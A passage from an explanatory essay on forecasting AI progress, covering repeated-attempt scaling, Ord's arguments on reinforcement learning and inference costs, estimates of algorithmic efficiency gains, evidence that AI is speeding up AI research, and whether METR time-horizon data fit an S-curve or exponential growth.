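| 10 | 1.50 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 83% |

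The power law is surprising because the chance of failing on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, 100 attempts solve the problem 63% of the time and 500 attempts solve it 99% of the time. But if p is 0.01%, 100 attempts solve it only 1% of the time.

As the number of attempts grows, the easier problems are all solved and the average success rate depends on the hardest ones. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the share of problems with a success probability near p is proportional to p^(b−1) for very small p. They also showed that, under mild conditions, no other pattern of difficulty produces this power law. The outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of success probabilities, much as the search for better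 designs depends on the tail of a distribution. In simulated tests, estimating the distribution of success probabilities directly gave the exponent from far fewer attempts than fitting a line to the success rates.

The tail could also hide a plateau. If the model has no chance of solving 20% of the problems, its success rate can never exceed 80%. A thousand failed attempts at a problem cannot show whether the model would never solve it or would solve it once in a million tries.

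Repeated attempts are useful only if the user can recognise a correct answer. In the example, 1,000 attempts produce at least one correct answer for 69% of the problems, but a randomly chosen attempt is still correct only 5% of the time. Choosing the most common answer helps when the model makes many different mistakes, but not when it usually makes the same one. A proof checker or a set of software tests can pick out the correct attempt. For a business strategy or a medical diagnosis there may be no quick check, so extra attempts help much less.

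### How reinforcement learning extends reasoning

Reinforcement learning can make a language model reason well for longer, because it rewards reasoning that reaches the right answer. If checking its work or trying a second approach leads to more correct answers, the model learns to do those things, and its reasoning gets longer. Telling an ordinary language model to write more does not have the same effect.

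Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, tried to separate the benefit of this training from the benefit of longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), he compared Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with the model it was probably built on. The reasoning model's scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens it used. Ord used that trend to estimate how it would have scored with answers as short as the older model's. He attributed any gain at that length to better reasoning per token, and the rest to using more tokens.

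| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer answers (percentage points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, competition mathematics | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longer answers used about 30 times as many tokens. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the effects of the training and the longer answers are hard to separate completely, because the older model could not have made good use of that many tokens without the training. But the comparison shows that most of the improvement required extra computation for every question.

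In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord used charts published by OpenAI to compare how its reasoning models improve with more compute for reinforcement learning and with more compute at inference. Using 100 times as much compute at inference raised o1's score on AIME from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, around half as many points. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A later chart for o1 and o3 fits this estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

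Developers could afford such increases at first because they started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, scaling it up tenfold raises the total cost of training by only 9%. Once it takes as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI suggested that its reinforcement learning had reached that level with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord estimates that developers had by then scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the cost of training, and that the next million-fold increase would multiply the cost by a million.

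### Ord's case for diminishing returns, and the replies

Ord had made a broader version of this argument in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (January 2025). In the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. On Ord's view, the smooth trend lines that encouraged developers to build larger models are evidence of poor but predictable returns.

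Halving the loss is a demanding standard, however, because some loss is irreducible. If the floor is 1.8, going from 6 to 3 removes 71% of the reducible loss. Small improvements in accuracy can also matter a lot on long tasks, where errors compound. Ord acknowledges that the practical and financial value of AI may grow much faster than the technical measures.

Ord also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a constant factor but don't make the returns to scale diminish less steeply. That is true of most refinements to the Transformer, but probably not of the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which seems to have changed the slope of the scaling curve as well.

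If reinforcement learning is becoming too expensive to scale, most further gains from compute would have to come from inference, and the best models would keep getting more expensive to use. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord looked for signs of this in a METR chart of how models' time horizons grow with spending. Ord divided the cost of a task by the time it would take a human. At their cheapest, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 per hour of human work, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. But OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 per hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half.

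Models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord calls moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. But the chart covers few models, and the prices for some of OpenAI's models are METR's estimates. The method may also exaggerate the costs, because it divides the spending limit needed to reach a time horizon by the length of that horizon, and some of that spending may go on successful attempts at much longer tasks.

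The main reply is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper after models first reach it. METR (2026) distinguishes a model's score at a given level of spending from the spending needed to reach a given score. Ord's figures for agents describe the newest models when they first reach a level of performance. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a fixed level falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year.

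On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI attributes such savings to shorter reasoning, cheaper hardware, more efficient software and small models that learn from the outputs of large ones.

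Earlier data from Epoch AI showed prices falling even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level of performance. But those figures leave out reasoning models, and benchmarks may overstate the abilities of cheap models that developers have tuned to do well on them. The lower estimate of five to ten times is therefore a better guide, though it also depends on benchmarks. Epoch AI adds that prices could start to fall more slowly, since very small models may never be able to handle complicated tasks.

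The cost of the best AI performance can rise even as the cost of matching last year's best falls. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, a system that can do a job but costs ten times too much will become affordable in 1 to 1.4 years, and one that costs 100 times too much will take 2 to 2.9 years. High inference costs therefore delay the use of new abilities more than they prevent it, although the delay will grow if each generation starts further above an affordable price.

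The evidence on reinforcement learning is also limited. Epoch AI points out that Ord's estimate relies on a few points from one company's charts, and that better methods can make the returns much steeper. It cites a study in which one training algorithm improved scores more than twice as fast as another for each tenfold increase in compute. If a similar change doubled the slope in OpenAI's charts, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 100 times more reinforcement learning compute instead of 10,000 times. The study shows that Ord's figure is sensitive to the training method, but it used much less compute than o1 and o3 did, so it doesn't provide a better estimate.

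### The slowdown of late 2024

In late 2024, news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs were producing smaller improvements than leading AI companies had hoped. Ord later said that the growth of pretraining had "stalled out". A forecaster who extrapolated from pretraining alone would have predicted slow progress in 2025.

Reasoning models proved that forecast wrong. OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and other companies soon followed. In Ord's comparison, the reasoning model scored 49 percentage points higher than its predecessor on the mock AIME, probably without any new pretraining. As with Delphi's gain from reinforcement learning, no scaling law for pretraining could have predicted this improvement. Forecasters could fit separate curves to base models and reasoning models only once both existed.

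The episode was partly foreseeable. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI notes that many researchers had expected inference to become more important, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning worked only once pretrained models were good enough. On that reading, scaling was still driving progress, in a different form. But researchers could expect more reasoning to help without knowing when someone would get it to work or how large the gain would be.

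The same evidence is a reason not to extrapolate the rapid gains of 2025. If much of that progress came from scaling up reinforcement learning from almost nothing, developers can't repeat it at the same low cost. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended, so the continued progress of 2026 doesn't refute the argument.

Overcoming one obstacle does not show that developers will overcome the next. If a forecaster initially treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, seeing one success raises the average estimate from 50% to 67%, but the 90% interval still runs from 22% to 97%. Counting the failed prediction that text would run out by 2024 as a second success raises the average to 75%, with an interval from 37% to 98%. These estimates assume that the obstacles are alike, but later ones may be harder because developers have already used the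 easier solutions.

There may be a next solution even if none is obvious yet. Ord points out that people develop general intelligence without reading the whole internet, so a far more efficient way of learning must be possible. If someone discovered one that ran on existing data centres, AI performance could rise very quickly. But the human example doesn't help predict how many designs developers would have to try first.

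## How fast training methods improve, and how uncertain the estimates are

A forecaster who can't predict particular discoveries may still be able to extrapolate their average rate. Researchers usually express this rate as a yearly compute-equivalent gain, which combines improvements in algorithms and data.

Gains in training efficiency multiply the effect of a developer's compute. With five times as much compute and methods three times as efficient, a developer can match a model that would have taken 15 times as much compute under the old methods. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from less than 2x to about 60x, so forecasters who agree about the future supply of chips can still disagree about how good AI will be.

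### Two ways to estimate the rate

Both of the usual methods start from a list of released models, with each model's release date, training compute and score on some measure of performance. Developers often keep the compute secret, and models tend to solve each benchmark too quickly for researchers to use it for long. The lists are therefore short and contain many guesses.

One way to estimate how fast training methods improve is to choose a benchmark score and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. If that minimum falls from 10^24 FLOP to 10^23 in a year, the gain is 10x. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025, using several scores on an index that combines multiple benchmarks. The median trend across these scores was 16x a year, but an average weighted by Scher's judgement was about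 60x. The compute needed halves about every three months at the lower rate and every two months at the higher one.

With so few models at each score, comparing a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would multiply training efficiency by 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho treats such cases as outliers but admits that they weaken trust in the method.

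The other method fits one formula to all the models at once. A simple version is

score = a × log₁₀(compute) + b × (date in years) + c

Here, a is how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds, b is how many points a year of better methods adds at constant compute, and c is a constant. A year of better methods adds as many points as multiplying compute by 10^(b/a). If a is 10 and b is 5, the yearly gain is 10^0.5, or about 3.2x.

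This method uses more of the data, but it gives the right answer only if the formula is right. It is also hard to separate the effects of compute and date this way, because newer models have usually had more compute. In 2024, Ho and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate a gain of 3x a year. According to Epoch AI, in 2025 they reported 6x from their main model and 20x from ordinary least squares, a standard way of fitting a line.

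The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, on the same data and the same eight chips. The model can have only about 124 million parameters, and the organisers keep a record of every winning entry. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates from these records that the compute needed to reach that loss fell roughly 30-fold in the seven years since GPT-2 in 2019, or 1.6x a year.

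The table compares these estimates, along with one by Parker Whitfill and colleagues and Ho's own best guess. The last column shows the total gain if each yearly rate continued for five years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Stated range | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | One small model size, fixed data | 1.6x | None | About 10x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) | 243x |
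| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) | 243x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 2x to 50x (95%) | 7,776x |
| Ho's best guess | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) | 100,000x |
| Scher | Catching up with existing levels | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x (80%, for a forecast of 20x) | 1 million to 778 million |

### Why the estimates differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how fast developers catch up with performance that someone has already reached. Developers who follow have an advantage because they can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. This apparent gain of more than 30x could not have helped anyone build the first BERT,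 because distillation requires an existing model.

Catch-up rates therefore probably overstate how fast the best performance improves. It is hard to tell by how much, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very rapid progress.

Other estimates are probably too low for recent years because they leave out the later stages of training. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10x on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Gundlach's figure of 1.6x also excludes gains from better data and gains that appear only in larger models. A rough allowance for data raises it to about 2.2x.

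Ho's best guess of 10x a year is meant to cover everything, but a simple comparison suggests 2x to 5x. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and scores much higher on the MMLU exam questions. Ho calculates the lower figure from the usual relationship between compute and MMLU scores.

Whitfill has raised a more serious objection to the statistical estimates. One of Ho's papers assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. This assumption can make an estimate too high or too low, as two invented examples show.

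A forecaster can mistake a difference between companies for progress over time. Suppose company A reaches a certain score in January with 10^25 FLOP, and company B reaches it in July with a quarter as much. The forecaster would calculate a fourfold gain in six months, or 16x a year, even if B's methods had been four times as efficient all along and neither company had improved.

Suppose the company with the most compute also has the best methods. It trains with ten times as much compute as its rival, its methods are ten times as efficient, and its model scores 20 points higher. A formula that assumes equal methods attributes all 20 points to compute, although compute accounts for only ten. If scores later rise by 20 points in a year at constant compute, the formula gives a 10x gain in efficiency when the true gain is 100x.

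According to Ho, Whitfill argued that the true growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, could be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate. That would turn a gain of 6x a year into about 1.2x. Ho calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks the gain is probably several-fold a year, because different methods give estimates in that range.

### How much of the gain comes from data

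If efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone could produce this gain, since the two models are not very different. Scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows with training compute, could explain part of it, and better data could explain much of the rest.

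The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, but performs far better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks measure. Developers spend heavily on such data. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of about $1 billion a year.

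Millidge proposed a test that trains models with old and new recipes on old and new datasets, using the same compute, and predicted that the datasets would matter more. Patel and Han ran almost exactly this test in their 2026 experiments with small models. They found gains of 12.0x from data and 3.7x from model recipes. This supports Millidge's prediction, since data accounts for about two thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

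Gundlach is more sceptical and suspects that, at a fixed dataset size, better text has made training only two to four times as efficient since 2019. GPT-2 needed far more data than modern copies of it partly because OpenAI trained it on the same text many times, so some of the apparent gain comes from using data better. Gundlach also suggests that data may matter more on specialised benchmarks, which fits Millidge's explanation.

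The source of the gain matters for forecasting because different kinds of progress may run out at different times. If much of the gain comes from paying experts to write examples for particular tasks, it may not extend to tasks without such examples. Millidge thinks that covering every human skill this way would be extremely slow and expensive, and expects the cheap gains from data to slow. But Millidge also sees signs that new algorithms are starting to contribute more, so total progress need not slow.

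### How the uncertainty compounds

Differences in the yearly rate compound over time. At Ho's best guess of 10x a year, training methods would become 100,000 times as efficient in five years. At 2x a year, the bottom of the 80% interval, they would become 32 times as efficient, and at 50x, the top, about 312 million times. The high estimate is 25 times the low one after one year and nearly 10 million times the low one after five. Training compute growing fivefold a year would increase 3,125-fold over the same five years.

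This calculation assumes that the gain is the same every year and that forecasters don't know what it is. If the gain instead varied independently from year to year around a known average of 10x, good and bad years would partly cancel out. The five-year interval would then run from about 2,700x to 3.7 million x, which is far narrower than 32x to 312 million x. The wider interval is probably more realistic, because most of the uncertainty is about how fast methods have been improving on average.

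Loss varies much less than efficiency does. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a 32-fold efficiency gain removes about 46% of the loss above the floor, a 100,000-fold gain removes 87% and a 312-million-fold gain removes 97%. No experiment supports using the formula that far, but if it holds, loss will plateau sooner the faster methods improve, because less will be left to remove. Task performance could still improve a great deal after that, especially on long tasks.

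### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Until recently, people did nearly all the work of improving training methods. AI systems now do part of it, so a forecaster can't assume that the search for better methods will continue at its past pace.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

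The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

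METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The acceleration itself is also hard to see from outside, because a single jump followed by progress at the old rate could explain the scores of released models alone (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

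There is less public evidence about other developers. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Google DeepMind, in its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not yet reached.

AI has so far done poorly in tests of whether it can make discoveries by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to invent a better training method. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their results were compared with a recent human invention that they had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

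One invention is a small sample, but two earlier case studies had a similar outcome. In each, AI agents had six days to work on the main question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the case studies, argues that benchmarks exaggerate AI's research ability because they mostly use narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

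The NanoGPT records suggest a similar division of labour. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* counts a new optimiser called Muon, which cut training time by 21%, among the deeper human contributions. The essay also describes an AI system that wrote a piece of chip software at least 15% better than the best human versions. The experts who set that task thought the system's strategy was similar to those of the best human engineers, but better executed.

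These failures are compatible with METR's finding, because AI can speed up a company by writing code and running experiments even if people still supply the most important ideas. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. In terms of Evenson and Kislev's sugarcane model, AI is helping researchers grow more seedlings but has not yet invented anything like deliberate crossing. In that model, more trials bring gains sooner but don't raise the long-run rate of improvement.

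### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to double the rate of progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve tenfold. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, compute contributes 0.7 and methods contribute 1.0, for a total of 1.7. If compute growth stays the same, doubling the total to 3.4 requires methods to contribute 2.7, so they must improve 2.7 times as fast on that scale.

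Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the rate at which methods improve is proportional to the square root of each. If compute stays on its old path, improving methods 2.7 times as fast requires 2.7², or about 7.3, times as much labour. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Cotra therefore puts the present increase in labour at very roughly 10x, close to the 12x that Anthropic staff informally reported.

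Other evidence is less certain. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI tools, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculated that eight times as much code should make researchers more than twice as productive, though some colleagues at METR disagreed. Earlier, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speedup across all staff work very unlikely.

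Extra compute for experiments could also explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy them more of it. The essay uses the formula

rate of improvement ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If compute stays on its previous path, labour must rise about 6.1-fold for methods to improve 2.7 times as fast. If the company doubles its experimental compute relative to that path, labour has to rise only 3.5-fold for the same speed-up. Tadepalli estimates that this kind of adjustment reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

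The distinction matters for long-run forecasts because AI labour could grow quickly as models improve, while companies can expand experimental compute only as fast as they can pay for chips and power.

### Whether faster search can outrun harder discoveries

Better AI can do more research, which produces still better AI. Whether this leads to lasting acceleration depends on how quickly discoveries get harder to make. Economists describe this with a number r, where each doubling of cumulative research effort makes training methods 2^r times as efficient.

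Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it can do each month is proportional to the efficiency of its methods. Each doubling of cumulative research effort takes twice as much work as the one before. But the previous doubling made the AI 2^r times as fast, so the next one takes 2^(1−r) times as long.

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, so something outside the formula would have to stop the process. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and the eleventh takes four times as long as the first. A modest difference in r therefore determines whether the same feedback leads to explosive progress or a steady slowdown.

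Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, but Ho points out that they rely on the old figure of 3x a year for progress in methods. Because r is proportional to the logarithm of that gain, using 10x instead would roughly double r. That is a strong argument that AI could find discoveries faster than they get harder. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

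The main counterargument is that research needs experiments at scale. If many past gains appeared only because training compute grew, some of the progress that estimates of r attribute to researchers came from chips. A fixed supply of experimental compute also raises the r needed for acceleration. In Tadepalli's formula, increasing labour tenfold speeds up research only about 3.5-fold if compute stays the same, so lasting acceleration requires r above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, instead of 1.

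Waiting for large training runs could limit the speedup even further. If a fifth of a research project's time is spent waiting for these runs, even infinitely fast researchers could finish it only five times as quickly. More efficient methods would reduce the compute each experiment needs, but this helps less if developers have to test ideas at the largest scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI.

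Progress in data may depend less on large experiments. For example, AI systems might design better practice problems for reinforcement learning without more training compute, though Ho doesn't know how far this could go. Ho expects compute shortages to prevent extreme acceleration even after AI automates research, but gives about a 15% chance that methods would then become 100,000 times as efficient in one year. That gain would take five years at Ho's best guess for the current rate.

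## Telling a plateau from continued growth in past data

If AI speeds up its own development, or if shortages of compute hold it back, the effect should eventually appear in measured performance. But according to premise 4 of the argument, extending the curve of past results without studying these causes can't settle the long-run question, because past data fit both a plateau and continued growth.

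### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

A common mathematical description of a plateau is the S-curve, which rises exponentially, passes an inflection point and then levels off at a ceiling. If h is performance and t is the date in months, a standard S-curve has the formula

h = H / (1 + 2^(−(t − T)/d))

where H is the ceiling, T is the date of the inflection point and d is the doubling time at the start. Long before T, the power of 2 is much larger than 1. Ignoring the 1 gives

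h ≈ H × 2^(−T/d) × 2^(t/d)

which is ordinary exponential growth. The ceiling and the inflection date appear only in the product H × 2^(−T/d), so early data can fix that product but neither of its parts. If H doubles and T moves later by one doubling time, the product stays the same.

Suppose an AI's 50% time horizon doubles every seven months and is about one hour at month 0. Doubling the assumed ceiling then delays the inflection point by seven months and barely changes the early curve. The table gives the time horizon in hours for three ceilings and for growth with no ceiling.

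| Month | Ceiling 16 hours, inflection at month 28 | Ceiling 32 hours, inflection at month 35 | Ceiling 1,024 hours, inflection at month 70 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 28 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 42 | 12.8 | 21.3 | 60 | 64 |
| 56 | 15.1 | 28.4 | 205 | 256 |

At month 0, the lowest curve is 6% below the highest, a gap that growth would close in less than three weeks, but by month 56 the highest is 17 times the lowest. A forecaster who knew the inflection date to within a year would still know the ceiling only to within a factor of 3.3.

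An S-curve's doubling time starts to lengthen before the inflection point. At any moment it is d/(1 − h/H), where d is the initial doubling time, h is the current level and H is the ceiling. A seven-month doubling time therefore becomes 7.8 months at a tenth of the ceiling, 9.3 at a quarter and 14 at half, where the inflection occurs. But the curve takes only 11 months to go from a quarter of its ceiling to half. Developers may release just a few leading models in that time, and random differences between them can hide the slowdown.

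### How METR measures time horizons

Much of the debate about AI trends concerns METR's time horizons. To measure them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR relies on expert estimates instead for 29% of the 228 tasks.

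An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(task length)

where p is the agent's chance of success and a and b are constants for that agent. The time horizon is the length at which p is 50%, which works out as 2^(a/b). For GPT-5, in August 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. That doesn't mean GPT-5 had an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

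A time horizon has no maximum, unlike a benchmark score, so it can in principle keep growing exponentially. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the seven-month doubling time. The line accounts for 98% of the variation. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a finite date, but both fitted much worse.

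METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but it doesn't show that none exists.

### A fit that put the inflection point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, rather than offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they accept that exponential growth may continue.

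They also proposed a model with two components, because reasoning models had arrived partway through the record:

time horizon = c₁ × base ability × (1 + c₂ × reasoning ability)

In the fitted model, base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time, and reasoning ability is set to zero for AI models without reasoning training. Base ability is estimated to have passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off.

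Ge and colleagues proved a theorem that shows how a few components that each plateau can together look exponential. The theorem is about the product of k S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, each curve grows as e^x, where x is time, so the product grows as e^(kx). Each time a curve flattens, it stops contributing to the growth, and the coefficient of x falls by one. With three curves, growth goes from e^(3x) to e^(2x) to e^x. After the last curve passes its inflection point, the product stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum.

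In this simplified version, growth slows at every step, so steady exponential growth would require new components to appear as the old ones flatten. Ge and colleagues interpret METR's forecast this way, as an implicit prediction of further breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning. The theorem can't show whether reasoning was the last such breakthrough, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the technology.

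Their statistical evidence for the S-curve is much weaker than it looks. The average squared error was 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-component model and 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured these errors on the same 15 AI models they used to fit the curves. An S-curve with a distant ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best-fitting S-curve will always match the data at least as well as the best-fitting exponential, even if the true growth is exponential.

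Ge and colleagues also measured error in raw time rather than in logarithms, which gives long horizons far more weight. Missing a 150-minute horizon by 20% produces a squared error of 900, while missing a 4-minute horizon by 20% produces one of 0.64. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the latest few models and very little on the previous five years of data. METR had fitted its line to logarithms, which give both misses equal weight. The single S-curve also had an unfair advantage, because it was fitted to minimise the same error that Ge and colleagues used for the comparison. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of these limitations.

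### What later models showed

Models released after the fit provide a fairer test. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The fitted curve's inflection point, 6 June 2025, falls between the releases of o3, which had a time horizon of about an hour and a half, and GPT-5, which had one of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passed close to both, as its small error suggests, its ceiling was between about 3 and 4.6 hours.

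Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, four days before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, and METR added it to the plot later that month. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) gives its time horizon as about 12 hours. That is at least two and a half times the ceiling, and even half of Donahue's figure would be above it. The doubling time should have been longer after the inflection point than at the start of the curve, but the time horizon grew about fivefold in the six months after GPT-5, doubling about every two and a half months. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but it describes the effect on its measurements as slight.

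The exponential forecast was also too low. Extrapolating from GPT-5 with a seven-month doubling time gives a time horizon of about 4.1 hours in February 2026, a third of the measured figure. The two-component model's forecast for that date was almost the same. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's early 2026 update, estimates that time horizons were by then growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

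METR's measurements can't test the two-component model's more important prediction, that growth would level off after July 2026. Nguyen and Fithian note that the plot ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos. When METR added Mythos, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. To find the task length at which an AI fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the AI fails, and few of its tasks are now hard enough. If the plot had continued with the same tasks, it could have flattened even while AI models kept improving.

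The later results therefore rule out a ceiling of a few hours, but not an S-curve with a higher ceiling. A ceiling of 1,600 hours, or about nine months of full-time work, would be almost impossible to detect at a time horizon of 16 hours, because the doubling time would be only 1% longer than without a ceiling. From there, an exponential trend would reach 1,600 hours in less than four years if it doubled every seven months, and in two years if it grew tenfold a year. The two curves may therefore give similar predictions for the following year but vastly different ones for 2035.

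### Whether each doubling is an equal step

Extending the trend to longer tasks also assumes that each doubling of the time horizon represents a similar amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by reanalysing METR's results for 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and estimated its shape from the data.

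The curve was close to straight overall but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new method predicted success on unseen tasks better than the older one on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation.

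Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. Extending the trend is difficult because METR's tasks take a person at most about 30 hours, and nobody knows how much harder longer tasks are for AI. If month-long tasks are barely harder than week-long ones, time horizons could jump from a week to a month with little improvement in ability. If they are far harder, time horizons could stall for years while ability keeps rising at its usual rate.

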